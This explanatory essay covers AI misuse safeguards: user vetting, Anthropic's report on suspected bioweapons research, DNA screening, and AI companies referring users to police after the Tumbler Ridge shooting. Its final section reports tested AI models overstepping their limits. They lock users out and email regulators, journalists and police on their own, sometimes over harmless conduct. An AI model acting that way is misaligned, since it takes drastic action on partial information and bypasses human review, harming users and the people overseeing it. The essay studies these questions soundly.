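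Vetting is useful because it can provide evidence that a user is harmless. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people who ask an advanced virology question intends to misuse the answer, and a check approves 95% of genuine researchers but only 5% of people who intend misuse. Among approved users, the chance of misuse falls to about 1 in 1.9 million. The company can then answer questions it would block for unvetted users. The check still fails if a scientist at a real laboratory has harmful plans, and it excludes harmless people without the right credentials, such as some students and independent researchers.

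Some safeguards burden people whom no classifier has flagged. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable and Mythos, including business customers' data, to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. It says it won't train models on the data and will log all human access to it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some organisations that test AI models still withheld their private test questions from Fable because of this rule.

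### Suspected weapons research

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and wrote that it did not "assert that they intended harm". It banned accounts in these cases and shared findings from the first with government authorities. The table separates the kinds of evidence Anthropic gave.

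| Research | Content | Affiliation | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A plan to enhance its spread and immune evasion | Work planned at a military research institute | A platform that hid its users' location |
| Bird flu | A plan to study how it adapts to mammals | A credible institution | A hidden location and an anonymous-looking email address |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A study of immune evasion, focused on weakening the virus | A state-associated laboratory | An account that a reseller shared among customers |
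| Venoms | Designs for painkillers and other medicines, with possible harmful uses | A state-supported programme | Evasion of Anthropic's regional block |
| Toxins | Redesigned toxins, largely for medical purposes | A national research programme | Evasion of the block, and a request to keep the agents' identities vague in reports |

The content of the chikungunya and bird flu projects is good evidence that the research was risky. Making a virus spread more easily is dangerous even if the scientists want a vaccine, because the virus could escape from the laboratory or someone else could use the results. The other three projects are harder to judge from their content. The orthopoxvirus study aimed to weaken a virus, and the venom project had an explicit medical goal.

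Much of the suspicion in the first case came from the affiliation with a military institute. Anthropic says it investigated further because of the combination of that affiliation and the content of the requests, even though its classifier had already blocked them. A military link probably raises the odds of weapons work, but armed forces also develop vaccines to protect their troops. In the venom case, the suspicion came partly from outside assessments of the country, which raised concerns about that class of toxin and the use of AI for weapons. Those assessments apply to every scientist in the country who works on similar toxins.

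The concealment is weaker evidence of harmful plans than it seems. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in these regions, so any scientist there has to evade the block to use it, whatever they study. Evasion is therefore about equally common among users there with and without harmful plans, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Keeping the toxins' identities vague is stronger evidence, because a researcher doesn't need to do that to get access. But scientists also keep secrets to protect patents, or because their employer tells them to.

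Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous work as ordinary science, and that the scientists doing it may not know its purpose. It cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a good reason to restrict dangerous capabilities for everyone, but a poor reason to suspect a particular person, because research that looks innocent may simply be innocent and so isn't evidence of a weapons programme.

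Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. A filter based on affiliation alone would therefore have flagged mostly ordinary research.

The bans are better supported than the suspicion of weapons work. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic says it banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. The company could establish that someone had broken this stated rule without deciding what the research was for.

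Several accounts of the report made stronger claims than Anthropic did. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) attributed all 35 efforts to "possible state-funded bioweapons developers", although most were civilian. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence doesn't establish that any of the five scientists was developing a weapon, though Weber may have good reasons for his view.

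The word "blocked" in both headlines is also only partly right. The classifiers stopped the chikungunya requests and kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models. They let the orthopoxvirus application through and left the venom and toxin work largely unimpeded. Anthropic says it intended both of those outcomes, because the classifier is meant to keep *known* weapons from novices. The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

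The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, instead stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal safeguards protect against such uses. She also points to gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research.

### Screening orders for DNA

A biological design is harmless until someone makes it, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. In voluntary guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services asks these companies to check both the DNA sequence and the customer.

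Under the 2010 version, software compared each stretch of 200 DNA letters with known sequences and flagged the order if the closest match was to a regulated pathogen or toxin. Looking for the closest match avoids many false positives, because dangerous bacteria share many genes with harmless relatives. The 2023 revision recommends checking stretches of 50 letters and covers more sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity. This should catch more dangerous orders, but shorter stretches are more likely to match by chance.

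A company checks customers by confirming their identity and institution, comparing their names with government lists of restricted parties, and looking for warning signs such as an odd delivery address. If screening flags the sequence, staff ask why the customer needs it and may contact the institution's biosafety officer. They can refuse the order if the answers don't make sense.

Most flagged orders are probably harmless, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need genes from dangerous pathogens. DNA companies rarely publish how many orders they flag or what they find, so outsiders can't calculate what share of flags are right. Suppose a company flags 1,000 orders a year, and one comes from someone with harmful plans. Only 0.1% of the flags are right, but it would still be reasonable for the company to ask a few questions about each flagged order.

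Unlike a chatbot filter, a DNA company knows exactly what the customer wants to make and can usually take a day or two to ask about it. If DNA companies reliably screened orders, AI companies could answer more biology questions, because a person with a dangerous design would still have to get past another check. Screening is still voluntary, so an AI company can't assume that every supplier will do it.

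## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

A company can't take back a report to the police the way it can restore a blocked answer or a closed account. A case in which OpenAI chose not to report a user has done more than any other to change how AI companies decide whether to report.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

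The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, lived in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she shot dead her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at a school, and finally herself. Police said she also injured about 25 people (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). The Canadian Press (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. After her name became public, the company discovered she had used a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

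OpenAI's staff had disagreed about the first account. Several employees urged company leaders to alert the police, and some thought the chats showed an intention to commit real violence, according to The Peak's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and people who were at the school during the attack filed 30 more complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the new allegation that investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that politics or public relations played any part. In its statement as Bond quotes it, OpenAI doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

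### How the criteria changed

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible". A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will report them. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also wrote that the work with mental health, behavioural and police experts took place "several months ago", so the change wasn't purely a response to the attack.

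OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the full process. After an automated flag, a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context and decides whether it breaks the rules or indicates that the user "may carry out an act of violence". More serious cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

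The reviewer asks about a possibility, which is reasonable when deciding whether to look further. The test for a referral sounds more like a probability, but OpenAI doesn't say in the post how likely an attack must be. It adds that the criteria are flexible enough to cover a "potential risk" of violence when the user hasn't given details. Taken literally, a "potential risk" is the possibility of a possibility, which would cover almost any angry user. OpenAI must apply a stricter test in practice, because it reports very few people.

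Dropping the requirement for the three details should identify more real attackers, since they often leave those details out. But the details also help reviewers tell who is planning an attack. Without them, reviewers would need other evidence of preparation, such as signs that the user has bought a gun or watched the target. Otherwise, the looser rule will mostly add reports of people who write alarming things but have no plan to attack.

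### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the announcement omits which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compares with earlier quarters, and how many users or conversations they came from.

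According to Mother Jones (2026), ChatGPT has more than 800 million users. At 200 users a quarter, OpenAI reports roughly one in a million each year. That rate rules out mass reporting, but it doesn't measure how many of the reported users posed a real threat or how many attacks the police stopped.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports about two cases: a cyberstalking case in Florida and the arrest of a Brazilian farmer whom no court had found guilty.

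OpenAI is more open about government requests than about its own referrals. Its transparency page says that in the first half of 2026 it received 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 for other account data, and 28 emergency requests. In the following quarter, it made at least seven times as many referrals of its own as it had received emergency requests in those six months. Most urgent disclosures may now start with the company rather than the police, but the page doesn't count the ones the company starts.

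OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to specific figures. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals in which the police found evidence of preparation, the number in which they found no danger, and the number whose outcome OpenAI never learned.

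### Three people reported by AI companies

Individual cases show some of what a referral can lead to. The table draws on *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) for Brazil, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026) for Florida, and *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) for South Korea.

| | Brazil | Florida | South Korea |
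|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported by** | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **Alleged messages** | A man said he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son | A woman said she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later that she had a new gun | A man said he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight |
| **Response** | Arrest on 19 June 2026 and 54 days in custody | Arrest at home and a felony charge on 30 September | Police visit on 2 December, with a special operations unit on standby |
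| **Findings** | None on guilt by his release in August | None on guilt by early October | Police found no explosives and judged that he posed no danger |

In **Brazil**, police arrested the man on 19 June and said he planned to kill his son by the next day. A court released him on 13 August because the police had taken too long to finish their investigation and prosecutors had filed no charge. The court ordered him to wear an ankle tag and stay away from his son, and it did not find that he was harmless. According to Rijo, the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal if, for example, the conversation was partly a story. OpenAI didn't cause the delay, but a company that reports users to the police has to expect that some of them will spend weeks in jail before anyone tests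 the evidence.

*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Florida charge as a second-degree felony. The threat itself is the offence, so a conviction wouldn't establish that the woman had planned an attack. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. That wording is broader than OpenAI's test for referrals, which mentions only harm to other people.

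The South Korean case is the clearest false alarm. The man told police that he was annoyed by one of Claude's answers and had been swearing as a joke. His message still named a target and a means, so a rule requiring those details would not have excluded him, but there was no sign of preparation.

He sent the message on 24 November, and the police arrived eight days later. Anthropic passed it to the FBI immediately, but the FBI then had to contact the Korean police, who had to trace him. Eight days would have been plenty of time for a real attacker, but it is also long enough for quieter checks, such as whether a man in South Korea who threatens an office in California has booked a flight.

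Other referrals have turned out differently. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a man who told ChatGPT he would shoot his former girlfriend outside her gym if she rejected him. He had also harassed her with calls and texts and sent her photos of his guns. After OpenAI reported him, he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking. The plea confirms that the danger he posed to her went well beyond his chats, though it doesn't prove that he would have killed her.

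In Strasbourg in April 2026, by contrast, an elite French police unit arrested a man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. According to the news summary site Particle News, officers found no weapon and prosecutors dropped the case, but the man, who had a history of psychiatric problems, was then hospitalized involuntarily.

We can't estimate the precision of referrals from these five cases because news outlets report arrests but usually not false alarms.

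### Was the warning there to see?

The government of British Columbia has sued OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This claim is about what was possible, and it is probably true. Whether OpenAI should have called depends on how likely an attack seemed in June 2025 and how likely a call was to stop it.

People find it hard to answer such questions once they know what happened, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Kamin and Rachlinski told another group that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and most of them thought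 the city had been negligent.

Some of OpenAI's employees were worried eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, which is the best evidence that the warning was visible without hindsight. But to judge OpenAI's decision, we would also need to know how often employees urged a referral for users who then did nothing. If they had done so for three other users that year, they would have been right one time in four, but if they had done so for 300, they would have been right about 0.3% of the time. OpenAI could count these cases, and the count would be more useful for judging its decision than another description of the killer's chats.

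The chats are still the subject of legal disputes. OpenAI refused to give them to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It also challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*), and it has lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

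Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT gave the killer advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If she had those conversations after the June ban, they would be evidence that OpenAI failed to notice a banned user's return, not that its reviewers made a mistake in June.

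It is also unclear what the RCMP would have done with a report, or whether it would have changed anything. Mother Jones describes a long series of earlier warnings, including an involuntary hospital stay and a fire that brought police to the home in 2023. Police had at one point confiscated guns from the home and later returned them, though authorities say the killer used other guns in the attack. But a report would have added what OpenAI had read to what the police already knew. Together, a history of crises, guns in the home and detailed fantasies about shootings would have been much stronger evidence than any of them alone.

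That is a good argument for sharing information with people who can combine it, but it doesn't establish that a call would have prevented the attack. A coroner's inquest may help answer that question. It will examine the role of AI, whether state systems failed, how the killer got the weapons and what mental health care was available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

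### How many harmless people would a lower threshold report?

A rule that would have caught this account would also catch others like it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many there are, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

Mother Jones describes five attacks between January 2025 and February 2026 by people who had used ChatGPT beforehand: the Tumbler Ridge attack, a shooting at Florida State University, an explosion in Las Vegas, a stabbing at a Finnish school and a murder in Connecticut. To allow for attacks that nobody has connected with a chatbot, suppose there are 20 such attackers a year among 800 million users. The table also assumes that OpenAI would find more of these attackers as it lowered its threshold, but with diminishing returns.

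| Threshold | Users reported in a year | Future attackers among them | Users who would not attack | Chance that a reported user would attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user in 1,000,000 | 800 | 5 | 795 | 0.6% |
| 1 user in 100,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 7,990 | 0.13% |
| 1 user in 10,000 | 80,000 | 15 | 79,985 | 0.02% |

The first row is close to OpenAI's current number of referrals. If accounts like the one in June 2025 belong to about 1 user in 100,000, reporting them all would mean moving to the second row. Police would receive 7,200 more reports a year, five of which would concern a future attacker. If police stopped half of those attackers, they would prevent two or three attacks a year, and OpenAI would have reported nearly 2,900 harmless people for each attack prevented.

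The guess of 1 in 100,000 could well be too low. It would make accounts with disturbing violent content 150 times rarer than signs of suicidal planning, which OpenAI estimates appear in 0.15% of users' conversations in a given week. If such accounts are more common, the third row would be closer.

The number of attackers is just as uncertain, but even a large error wouldn't change the overall picture. With ten times as many attackers in the second row, almost 99% of the reported users would still not attack anyone. Even in the Australian study of people convicted of threats to kill, only 3% went on to commit a homicide. (Some users who would never attack anyone might still be violent in lesser ways, or badly need help.)

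Whether the extra reports are worthwhile depends on what the police do with them, since a milder response justifies a lower threshold. If a trained officer spends an hour checking records and perhaps calling a relative, 7,200 reports would take 7,200 hours, or a year's work for about four full-time officers. That seems worthwhile if it prevents even one mass shooting. But if each report brings armed officers to someone's door, the same policy would frighten thousands of harmless people every year and might get some of them killed. A company can't choose how the police respond, and it may know little about the police in the country where it sends the report.

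### The disagreement over reporting

The victims' families and the British Columbia government think OpenAI should have reported what it saw. Their strongest point is that nobody else could have seen it. People can notice a threatening post on social media and call the police, but usually only the company can see a user's chatbot conversations.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves because the people who oversee safety also profit from the product. Some threat assessors who spoke to Mother Jones were also critical. One said organisations often document a concern, then talk themselves out of reporting it because they fear making a wrongful accusation. A Canadian law enforcement source thought OpenAI had banned the account to limit its own risk.

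If a company bans a user without telling the police, it can no longer watch the conversation, but the user can still open another account or switch to a different chatbot. A threat assessor said that users often get round bans and carry on. OpenAI shouldn't assume that a ban has reduced the danger, though this doesn't mean it should report everyone it bans for violent content.

OpenAI argues in its defence that reporting can also do harm. After the attack, the company cited users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit causes people and their families. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators know one of their decisions could stay with them for life.

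Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often mishandled the reports they receive. He still thinks companies should be liable if their chatbots encourage violence. These views are consistent, because a company doesn't have to report anyone to make its chatbot less likely to discuss an attack.

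People in distress may also stop talking to a chatbot if they think it might call the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. That may reassure some people, but it is of limited comfort to someone who has both suicidal and violent thoughts. The two often occur together in mass shooters, and presumably in many people who never hurt anyone.

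There is some evidence from psychotherapy that a duty to report can backfire. Many American states require therapists to act on a patient's threats, and Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) found that mandatory duties to warn were associated with a 5% increase in homicides. Patients may have kept quiet about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. The study was a comparison of states over time, not an experiment, and a chatbot isn't a therapist, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to AI companies.

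Fear of the police could stop many people from confiding in ChatGPT. If 0.15% of its 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, that is 1.2 million people, and deterring just 1% of them would affect 12,000. How much harm this did would depend on what the chatbot would have told them. Some would miss a suggestion to call a helpline or talk to a friend. Others might be better off not confiding in it. A psychiatric expert told Mother Jones that chatbots can be very good at "the care and feeding of a delusion".

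Companies have options besides banning a user or calling the police. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if the user keeps doing so. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their teenager's account over violence. A parent often knows whether there is a gun in the house, so an alert is one of the few responses that can add new information without involving the police. It doesn't help if the parent is the danger or if the user is an adult living alone.

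On the available evidence, a company should report a user when the conversation contains a specific sign of preparation, or when an attack might be so close that there is no time to look for such a sign. The Brazilian messages meet this test because the man wrote that he had tried to hire a killer. The Florida messages probably do too, because the woman wrote that she had just got a gun, which police could check. The South Korean message does not meet it. Nobody can apply the test fairly to the June 2025 account without reading what OpenAI's reviewers read.

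### When an AI model contacts the authorities itself

Employees reviewed the Florida messages before Anthropic reported them, and OpenAI describes a similar human check. An AI agent with email access could write to the authorities on its own, without this review.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes tests in which the model had access to a computer's command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction to take initiative. It often locked users out of the system or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it wrote to US regulators about a company that seemed to have falsified drug trial data. Anthropic warned that such actions could be mistaken if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

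Models from other developers can behave in the same way. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models in staged cases of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving it a more complex task, or a clear procedure and more tools, lowered it. Whether a model reports a user may therefore depend as much on how the model was set up as on what the user did.

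Later in 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another in invented situations. Some models tried to report companies for conduct that was explicitly harmless in the scenario, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were following a familiar story about corporate wrongdoing instead of weighing the harm. These are especially bad false positives because the conduct posed no threat.

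Developers now instruct their models not to make such reports. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, at least for now. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle, but thinks Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also tells them not to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

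These instructions are sensible given the number of conversations. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones. If it wrongly contacted the authorities once in every 10 million queries, it would send 250 false reports a day, about as many referrals as OpenAI made in the entire third quarter of 2026.

If a user seems to be plotting a murder, a model has options between staying silent and calling the police. It can refuse to help, urge the user to get support, and send an urgent alert to the company's own reviewers, who can look for signs of preparation before they involve anyone else. The alert has to be urgent because the conversation may be the only warning, and a reviewer might otherwise read it too late.
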